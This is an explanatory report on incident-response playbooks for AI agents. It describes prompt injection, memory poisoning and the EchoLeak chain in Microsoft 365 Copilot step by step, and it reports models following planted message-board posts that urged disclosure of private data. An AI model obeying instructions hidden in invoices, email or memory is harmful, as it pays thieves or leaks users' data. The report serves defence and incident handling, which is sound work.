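# Security playbooks for AI agents: vulnerability classes without established detection and response practice

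## What a security playbook is and what it assumes

A security playbook is a written and rehearsed sequence of steps for handling one kind of incident, such as a ransomware infection, a stolen password or an attack on a website. Organisations prepare playbooks so that staff on duty do not have to work out under pressure whom to call, which server to disconnect and which files to keep as evidence. Most existing playbooks were developed for conventional software, which follows its programmers' instructions. Many organisations now also run AI agents, which work out their steps as they go and can go wrong in ways that the writers of older playbooks did not consider.

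The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's security. A security operations team monitors and investigates alerts day to day, and incident handlers take over when an alert turns out to be real. According to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), handlers confirm that an incident has occurred, collect evidence, limit the damage, find the root cause and restore operations. This document, which practitioners usually call SP 800-61r3, is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Handlers may be employees, contractors or outside specialists on call. The organisation's leadership may keep control of decisions with large consequences for the business, such as shutting down a critical service.

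### An AI agent at work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools (email, files, code, payments) that chooses its own next steps to complete a task. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. Each morning a clerk types "process the new invoices". The model receives this request with the company's standing instructions and outputs a text command to fetch the unread mail. An ordinary program around the model reads the command, fetches the mail and adds it to the model's input. The model then outputs a command to fetch the matching purchase order. If the amounts agree, it outputs a command to make the payment; if they don't, it writes a note to the clerk. The loop runs until the inbox is empty, and nobody has set the order of the steps in advance.

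A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. Here, that is the company's instructions, the clerk's request, the supplier's email, the purchase order and any notes the agent saved the week before. The agent reaches the mail server and the payment system through an account with its own keys and permissions, which together make up the agent identity. A payment from that account looks the same to the bank whether the clerk wanted it, the model made a mistake, or a sentence hidden in a supplier's attachment caused it.

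### From policy to playbook

Nelson and colleagues, following a 2014 US statute, define a security incident as an occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or one that violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The second part of this definition does not require an attacker, but all seven of the examples that follow it describe an attacker's actions, such as flooding a service with traffic, deploying ransomware, or using phishing emails (messages that trick the recipient) to take over accounts and commit fraud.

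A playbook is the most concrete layer of an organisation's preparation for incidents. The incident response policy comes first and settles questions such as who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. Procedures based on that policy explain how to do the technical work, and a playbook arranges them as steps for people to perform in a given situation. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists the typical parts of a playbook: a description of the incident, ways to detect it, criteria for its severity, containment steps, procedures for eradication and recovery, and a communication plan. Because nobody can write a playbook for every possible event, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to cover the most common types of incident and important processes they may need urgently, such as rebuilding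 the platform through which everyone logs in.

The best-known public examples are the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of US civilian government networks, wrote them under a presidential order. Three terms from the incident playbook recur throughout the field. Containment means stopping further damage, for instance by isolating machines or changing passwords and keys. Eradication means deleting what the attacker left behind and fixing the weakness that let them in, often by reinstalling whole systems from clean copies. Recovery means reconnecting the systems, testing them and watching for signs that the attacker has returned.

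### The incident cycle, old and new

For more than a decade, incident handlers learned incident response as a cycle of four phases, with lessons from one incident informing preparation for the next. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the 2012 edition of SP 800-61, presented it this way. Nelson and colleagues, who dropped the cycle in April 2025, explain that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and mostly narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so waiting until the end to draw lessons takes too long.

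The new cycle uses the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect form the base level, where the organisation continuously sets policy, keeps track of its systems and risks, and maintains safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover form the level above, which is the incident response itself. A category called Improvement sits between the two levels and collects lessons from every Function at any time. The old phases map onto the new scheme as follows.

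| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in SP 800-61r3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, with Improvement |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and Recover, with Improvement |
| Post-incident activity | Improvement |

The revision changed the overall framework far more than the response steps. Nelson and colleagues left out technical detail because, they say, it changes too often for a single static publication. For sample playbooks they refer readers to CISA's, which still follow the four phases of the 2012 version. They also tell organisations to use whichever response cycle suits them. Three US agencies drew on the 2025 document for the voluntary practices they issued in October 2026 for incidents in AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

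### Playbooks that a machine can read

Many playbooks are documents for people, but a security team can also write one as a file that software carries out. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a November 2023 specification from the standards body OASIS, defines a common format for such files. CACAO stands for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file in JSON format that contains workflow steps, the commands for each step, the "agents" that carry out the commands, and the "targets" the commands act on. This use of "agent" predates AI agents and is unrelated to them. For example, an alert might trigger a step that orders the firewall to block an address, and the next step might open a ticket for a handler.

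To help organisations exchange playbooks safely, the format lets authors sign them digitally and allows only a playbook's creator to issue a new version under the same identifier. Anyone else who changes the playbook must give it a new identifier. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need some modification before they run elsewhere, because organisations have different equipment.

The specification sorts playbooks into eight types, including detection, investigation, notification, mitigation and remediation. The difference between the last two matters for AI agents. A mitigation playbook limits harm when a repair is not yet possible, for example by taking a device off the network. A remediation playbook then returns the system to a known good state, and the team reverses the temporary measures. OASIS notes that mitigation "usually precedes remediation", so teams normally expect a repair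 to follow.

### A worked example: SQL injection

Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL command. If a visitor enters `tom`, the database looks up that user's balance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives the classic hostile input in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*: `tom' or '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since one always equals one, the condition is true for every row, and the database can return every customer's balance.

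In 2018, Indonesia's national cyber agency, Badan Siber dan Sandi Negara, published a playbook for SQL injection attacks, *Panduan Penanganan Insiden Serangan SQL Injection*. Its first step, before any attack, is to prepare a response team, a diagram of the website's components and a set of scanning tools. When an intrusion detection system raises an alert, the handlers type test strings such as `OR 1=1` into the login form to check whether the site is vulnerable. They search the error, access, database and firewall logs for strings that attackers use, and look for unauthorised database users and backdoors on the web server.

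Next, during containment, the handlers copy all the data on the web server to an external disk as evidence. If the attack came from another machine on the network, they physically cut that connection and investigate the machine. They then delete any malicious files and block the network address and port involved.

The lasting repair is a patch, and OWASP's preferred method is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database the complete command first, with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name afterwards. Nothing the visitor types can then become a command, so the database searches for a user whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. A few parts of a query, such as table names, cannot take a placeholder, and for these OWASP recommends accepting only values from a fixed list. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered parameterised queries since 2004,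 according to *FBI, H-ISAC TLP Clear Secure by Design Alert* (2024), the American Hospital Association's copy of a warning from CISA and the FBI. The two agencies urged software makers to eliminate "this entire class of defect" from their products.

Afterwards the handlers change users' passwords, restore the database, restrict direct access to it and run a penetration test, in which testers attack the site to find remaining holes. The final report describes what happened and how to prevent it from happening again.

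SQL injection has a known fix, but CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* notes that it is still common and that others have considered it "unforgivable" since at least 2007. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited SQL injection flaws in MOVEit, a file transfer product from Progress. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports that Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June. Patches block later attacks through the same flaws but cannot protect data that has already been stolen. By the security firm Emsisoft's count, the thefts affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people.

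### Six assumptions

The SQL injection playbook works because several things are true of websites and databases. Its authors had no reason to spell them out.

1. Somebody can remove the flaw. After the patch, that query is no longer open to injection, and the blocks on the attacker matter less. For AI agents the equivalent patch is missing, because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

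2. Responders can reproduce the incident. A handler types `OR 1=1` to confirm the weakness and can type it again to confirm the repair. The same input to the same program gives the same answer, so one clean retest means something. CISA likewise wants agencies to be able to replicate and analyse a compromised machine.

3. There is an intruder. The handlers look for someone's address, someone's backdoor, someone's extra database account. CISA's incident playbook applies to "confirmed malicious cyber activity" and leaves aside incidents that appear to result from unintentional behaviour only. The habit persists in early thinking about AI. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists three roles for AI in an incident: a target, a deceiver, or a force-multiplier for attacker or defender. None of them is an AI system that causes the incident on its own.

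4. Defenders can recognise the attack. Injection strings leave a visible pattern in the logs, and detection tools know many of them. CISA already warns that simple indicators such as network addresses go stale when attackers move, and it recommends watching for patterns of behaviour against a baseline of normal activity. That still requires the harmful behaviour to look different from ordinary work.

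5. Isolating a machine or an account ends the harm. The handler pulls a cable, blocks an address or changes a password, and the attacker loses access. CISA adds that attackers often keep several ways in, which makes the job longer without changing its nature.

6. The organisation holds the records it needs. The Indonesian handlers find their logs in a standard directory on their own server.

Security teams have met exceptions to every one of these assumptions. Phishing exploits people's willingness to trust a message, which no patch removes, and nobody can replay an employee's decision to click. Organisations therefore train their staff and limit what a single stolen account can do. An insider who abuses legitimate access is not an intruder, and the activity may look like normal work. CISA tells responders to check whether a suspicious login is an administrator installing updates, and Nelson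 and colleagues involve the human resources department when an employee may have caused an incident on purpose. Locking a stolen account does not end the damage from fraud, because the money has gone. Cloud providers often hold the records, and Nelson and colleagues advise settling in the contract who does what, including how information flows.

Some of the playbook's assumptions were therefore already weak before AI agents, and the question is how much agents weaken each one further. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed this at a NIST workshop in May 2026. Four of the difficulties reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* correspond to assumptions on the list: ordinary monitoring may miss an attack on an agent, isolating one machine may not stop the agent, the incident may be hard to reproduce, and vendors may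 control the records. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which experience with phishing and fraud does not fully prepare a team for. NIST concluded that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. It plans to revise SP 800-61 accordingly but has set no deadline.

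## Context steering: taking over an agent through the text it reads

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and a supplier sends it an invoice with a sentence hidden in white type on a white page. The sentence contains a new bank account number and a request not to mention the change. A clerk who opened the invoice would not notice the sentence, but the model receives it as part of its context, next to the company's own instructions, and may output a command to pay the new account. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server, and every program has worked as its developers intended.

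Context steering means changing what an agent does by controlling part of its context. Most papers use "prompt injection" for text that a model treats as an instruction although it came from an untrusted source. An injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in material the agent reads during its work, like the invoice. Other papers use "goal hijack". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits that idea to a 2022 paper by Perez and Ribeiro, who meant forcing a model to carry out an attacker's task. Both terms suggest a hostile command, but context steering also covers text without a command, such as a false statement about company policy, which includes some of the hardest cases.

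### Jailbreaks, SQL injection and fraud

A jailbreak is a prompt an attacker writes to make a model give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In context steering, the person using the agent is usually the victim, and the action can be an ordinary one, such as paying an invoice. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to stop it from paying the wrong account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate test results for the two problems.

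SQL injection is a closer relative of prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups the two with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, as attacks in which a system mistakes an outsider's data for a command. Engineers dealt with the older vulnerabilities by changing the structure of the system, for example by using parameterised queries for databases. Those queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, and English has no such grammar.

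OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to social engineering, in which an attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to manipulate staff, according to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026). There is no patch for either, but a suspicious clerk can phone the supplier, and a trick that fools one clerk may fail on another. By contrast, someone attacking an agent can often buy access to the same model, test hundreds of wordings in private, and send the best one to every company that uses that model.

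### How hostile text gets in

Narisetty and colleagues treat the operator's standing instructions and the user's own request as trusted, and everything else that enters the context as untrusted, including web pages, files, email, tool results, saved memory and other agents' output. By that standard, nearly everything the invoice agent reads is untrusted.

Sometimes the user is the attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to win a large discount. For an outsider, email is the easiest route because it requires only an address, whereas a hostile web page works only if the agent visits it.

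Many assistants also search a company's files and add the best matches to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search typically ranks documents by relevance, regardless of who wrote them. David C's December 2025 article for the NCSC, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a tool that scores CVs for recruiters. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, the model may comply.

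A model learns what a tool does from a short description, usually written by the tool's supplier. This description often sits in the context even when the task doesn't require the tool. A malicious supplier could therefore add a sentence to the description of a currency converter to steer tasks that have nothing to do with currency.

Other agents can pass on instructions too. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where planted posts urged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

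### Memory poisoning

Many agents save notes at the end of a session, and software puts the relevant ones back into the context later. Memory poisoning is planting steering text in those notes, or in a document store or configuration file, so that it influences the agent again in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes an email that misstates a user's preferences so that the agent also sends outgoing invoices to an attacker's address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the request as a standing preference and apply it to every later invoice, even after the email has left the context.

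Early attacks required a lot of access. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker plants malicious records in the agent's memory or knowledge base and ties them to a trigger phrase. Memory systems commonly convert text into coordinates and look up the records nearest to the current query. The attack searches for a phrase that moves any query containing it into a small, separate region, so that the lookup returns the planted records. It worked on three agents and doesn't require training the model. But Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker can rarely write to the memory directly or put a trigger phrase into somebody else's question.

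The MINJA attack uses only questions that an ordinary user could ask. For example, an attacker might want a medical agent whose users all share one memory to answer questions about patient A with patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks a harmless question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under B. The agent follows the note in its reasoning, and the system saves both the question and the reasoning. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter notes until the question looks entirely normal but the saved reasoning still contains the false link. When another user asks about A, the agent receives these records from memory as worked examples and tends to copy them.

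Dong and colleagues tested their attack on three agents, for shopping, medical records and general questions. They got malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended reasoning in 76.8%. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and the attack depends on users sharing a memory. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), such attacks assume too much, because they give the adversary either access to the memory store or a login to the agent, which an outsider would first have to steal. This criticism is weaker for a company-wide assistant with a shared memory, because every employee already has a login.

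Research in 2026 turned to outsiders who only leave text where an agent will read it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found four ways such text reaches long-term memory. The text can ask the agent to remember something. It can look like a fact that the agent's standing instructions tell it to save. It can survive the summary that the software makes when the context fills up, which is more likely if the text repeats a claim several times. Or it can shape a task that the agent then turns into a reusable procedure.

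Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, the hostile text reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once there, it influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. When the two stages are combined for each type of attack, about 5% of attempts succeeded on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when it calls a search tool. For email, Slack and web browsing, the testers gave the agent a labelled block of text instead of letting it fetch the material, so the figures are rough guides to real deployments.

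In November 2026, Yang and colleagues compared five open-source memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model. They added hostile text once, to a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. All five systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. When a second model rewrote the hostile text to suit a particular memory system, attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31%. Yang and colleagues also saw agents write new copies of the hostile text into memory during later tasks, which makes clean-up harder.

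### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have permission to open. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack as follows.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot, phrased as a routine business request to the human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts does not flag it.

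2. Later the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot collects relevant material, including the attacker's email, and places it in the same context as internal documents.

3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out sensitive details and writes them into a web address inside its answer. Copilot removed ordinary external links from answers, but it missed a less common notation that puts the address at the end of the text.

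4. The address belongs to an image, so the employee's software tries to load it without waiting for a click.

5. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetches the attacker's address and delivers the data with it.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

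Microsoft changed the service on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June and knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, since the only known attackers were the researchers.

Microsoft's later changes, as Reddy and Gujral describe them, strip images and the unusual link notation from incoming external content and reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some settings. These changes block one route for leaking data, but the model still reads a stranger's email and a confidential file together, with no reliable way to give them different authority.

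Copilot's history supports this reading. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide the results as invisible characters in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later Aim Security had a new attack chain that needed no click. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a related attack called ShadowLeak used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out data from a connected Gmail account, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

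### What a CVE entry can record

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a shared reference number. The entry lists the product and the type of harm, which is disclosure of information over a network with no action by the user. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

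Security teams normally use such an entry to find the affected machines, install the corrected version and close the ticket. None of those steps applied here, because Microsoft runs the service and had already fixed it. Customers could learn from the entry that the flaw had existed, which would justify checking old records, but not how exposed they had been, since that depended on which files their own Copilot could open. The entry also didn't cover the model's general tendency to follow instructions in email, because that isn't a defect of a particular version, so the next chain of tricks will need a new entry. A company that builds its own agent from a model, some instructions and a few tools may get no entry, because nobody else runs that combination.

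### The NCSC's argument

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why these repairs are limited. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, but a language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the company's rules and a stranger's email. Marking untrusted passages, or training the model to prioritize its operator's instructions, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks. David C infers that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

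The practical advice draws on an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. The invoice agent can make payments and the supplier can't, so the supplier gets the agent to make one. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Ordinary code outside the model should limit what the agent can do. One rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that an agent processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. Where the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

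The weakest step in the argument is from "predicts the next token" to "may never be fully mitigated". A model's predictions depend on everything in its context, including marks that show where a passage came from, so a model could in principle learn to ignore instructions in marked passages almost every time. Whether training achieves this is an empirical question. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably got models to separate instructions from data, but those results may not hold as models improve. Prediction cannot provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, which holds for every possible input. David C's advice to limit the impact of attacks still applies even if models become far more resistant, as long as some attacks succeed and the agent can do serious damage.

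### Keeping hostile text away from the tools

Some researchers have tried to recover a guarantee through the design of the system around the model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, classes these designs as execution-level defences because they constrain what the agent does instead of cleaning what it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle behind them, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They offer six patterns, which would work roughly like this for the invoice agent.

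| Pattern | How the agent would work | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the clerk's request into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Influence the choice of command, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it opens any invoice | Change the details of a call, such as an amount |
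| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each invoice and may return only a yes, a no or a number | Make the answer for that invoice wrong |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees the invoices, and ordinary code passes it sealed results from a model without tools | Put a false value inside a sealed result |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program first, and the program processes the invoices | Alter the data that the program carries |
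| Context minimisation | The software deletes the clerk's request from the context once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before the deletion |

The right-hand column matters for payments. An agent that has committed to reading the invoice, fetching the purchase order and paying will still pay a thief if it takes the account number from a forged invoice. The pattern stops the invoice from adding a new step, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger. Protecting the payment also requires a rule in ordinary code, such as one that allows payments only to accounts already on the supplier register.

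CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, builds in checks of this kind. A model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a special interpreter runs it, tracking where each value came from and who may receive it. The interpreter checks this information against a policy before every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the injection attacks CaMeL covers succeeded on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Its developers also demonstrated two ways information could still leak indirectly, one of them through errors an attacker deliberately triggers.

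A company would have to rebuild its agent to use CaMeL, but Progent, another 2025 system, can sit between an existing agent and its tools and check each call against rules. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added attacks designed to get round Progent's rules. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and to 2.6% with the tailored attacks. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. The test was small, with eight user tasks in each of three settings, and the testers work for a firm that builds products on the same approach. They think the tailored attacks may have been weak.

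How much usefulness an agent loses under these designs depends largely on how much of its job consists of acting on other people's text. An assistant that summarises documents loses little if it can't send email, but the invoice agent exists to act on documents from outside. Narisetty and colleagues regard such tasks as the deepest open problem in the area. The usual answer is to ask a person to approve the action, but people who approve hundreds of requests soon stop reading them.

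### Training models to resist

The other reply to the NCSC is that models are getting better at ignoring planted instructions. Published results for 2026 models support this, but they vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives those for later Claude models. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

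| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with safeguards, 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
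| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their Gray Swan figures separately and may have used different settings, so comparing models from the same company is safer than comparing models across the two. Within each company, a single change of model cut the rate by about two thirds, so an upgrade may be the cheapest defence available to organisations running agents.

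The tests probably overstate the models' resistance a little. OpenAI's Gray Swan benchmark contains 1,810 attacks that people had devised by April 2026, months before Astra's release in September, so none of them was aimed at Astra's particular weaknesses. OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's resistance to indirect injection at 99.79%, but they use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that also helped to train the model. Narisetty and colleagues recall that most of an earlier generation of defences, including filters and specially trained models, had reported almost no successful attacks on fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues then designed attacks specifically against twelve of these defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Nobody has shown that the newest models would fare as badly, and attack success rates have also fallen on tests from outside the companies, which suggests a more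 general improvement.

After an upgrade, hostile text fails more often but not every time, so an upgrade is not equivalent to a patch. A remaining success rate for attacks of 2% or 8.5% may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies but unacceptable for one that pays suppliers, particularly because attackers can try repeatedly.

### Text without orders, and users who paste

Suppose a company asks an agent to recommend one of three payroll providers. One provider has published a long page that accurately lists its rivals' failures and leaves out its own. The agent finds the page and recommends that provider. The page contains no commands, and its author may never have thought about AI agents.

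By the definition above, the page has steered the agent, but advertising has always done much the same to human buyers. A filter that looks for planted instructions would find none. Designs that limit an agent's actions don't help either, because the harm lies in the recommendation. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such designs leave misleading text untouched, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude defending against it from their goals.

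False statements are a little easier to deal with, since somebody can check them. In one attack by Dash and colleagues, a network guide claims that users must regularly re-enter their passwords at a certain address. The guide gives the agent no orders, but the agent may save the claim because it looks useful. Attacks of this type reached memory in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes, so strict rules about what an agent may save make a difference. The accurate but one-sided page would leave an incident handler with nothing to delete. The remedies there are the same as for any careful purchase, such as consulting several independent sources and leaving large contracts to a person.

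Users can also bring in hostile text without knowing it, for example by copying a passage with hidden instructions from a website into a request. Most of the protective designs trust whatever the user enters, so the agent treats the hidden instructions as the user's own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan does not prevent this, because the model draws up the plan after reading the poisoned request. Deleting the request afterwards protects only the later steps.

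Software could mark pasted text as untrusted, and for some tasks that would be enough. But people often paste text because they want the agent to act on it. For example, a manager might copy in a customer's email and type "please do what she asks". The agent then has to decide which of the customer's requests the manager meant. If it acts on one the manager didn't intend, the log will still show the request as coming from an authorised employee.

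## Non-deterministic execution: the same attack with different results

When the finance team reports that the invoice agent has paid a stranger, an incident handler would normally repeat the attack on a test system by loading the same invoice and typing "process the new invoices". This time the agent may ignore the hidden sentence and pay the right supplier. The handler can't determine from one test whether somebody has already fixed the problem or the attack only works some of the time.

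Non-deterministic execution means that the same agent, given the same task, can take different steps and reach different results. The SQL injection playbook relies on a single retest to confirm a repair, which works only if repeating an attack gives the same result. For an agent, the handler has to measure how often the attack works before and after the repair.

### Where the variation comes from

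Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of token i is e^(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where zᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example of a customer support agent choosing among four actions with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20%, asks a question 14% and denies the request 2%. Halving the temperature cuts the denials to about 0.1%, and doubling it raises them to 8%.

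The random draw comes from an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. Somebody who controls the model, the context, the hardware and the seed can repeat a run exactly, but customers of a hosted model rarely control all of these. Some vendors let customers set a seed but promise only a best effort to reproduce the output.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why in September 2025. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, changes the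 order in which the chips add numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different token.

The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

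Developers have since reduced the slowdown from deterministic execution, to about 34% in the serving software SGLang, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Deterministic requests can still slow down other requests, however. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests required a deterministic answer. Non-determinism also has other causes. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, whose results can depend on whether the server reuses stored calculations for the beginning of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also change the responses, so replaying an incident on different hardware may not reproduce it, even with identical settings.

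The context is a third source of variation. If the handler replays the invoice on Tuesday, the inbox contains Tuesday's mail, the agent may have saved new notes, and a search may return other documents. The clerk's request looks the same, but the model receives a different input. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed doesn't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a connection from timing out.

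Finally, the vendor may have updated the model or the servers since the incident. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST by five researchers, warns that each update can change an agent's reliability in ways its accuracy score doesn't show. A replay may then fail only because the handler tested a different model.

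### How small differences grow

In a chatbot, a different token often changes only the phrasing. An agent acts on its output and reads the result, so one changed token can lead to a different tool call and then to different later steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this with 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five, so the outcome depended on the run for more than a third of the tasks.

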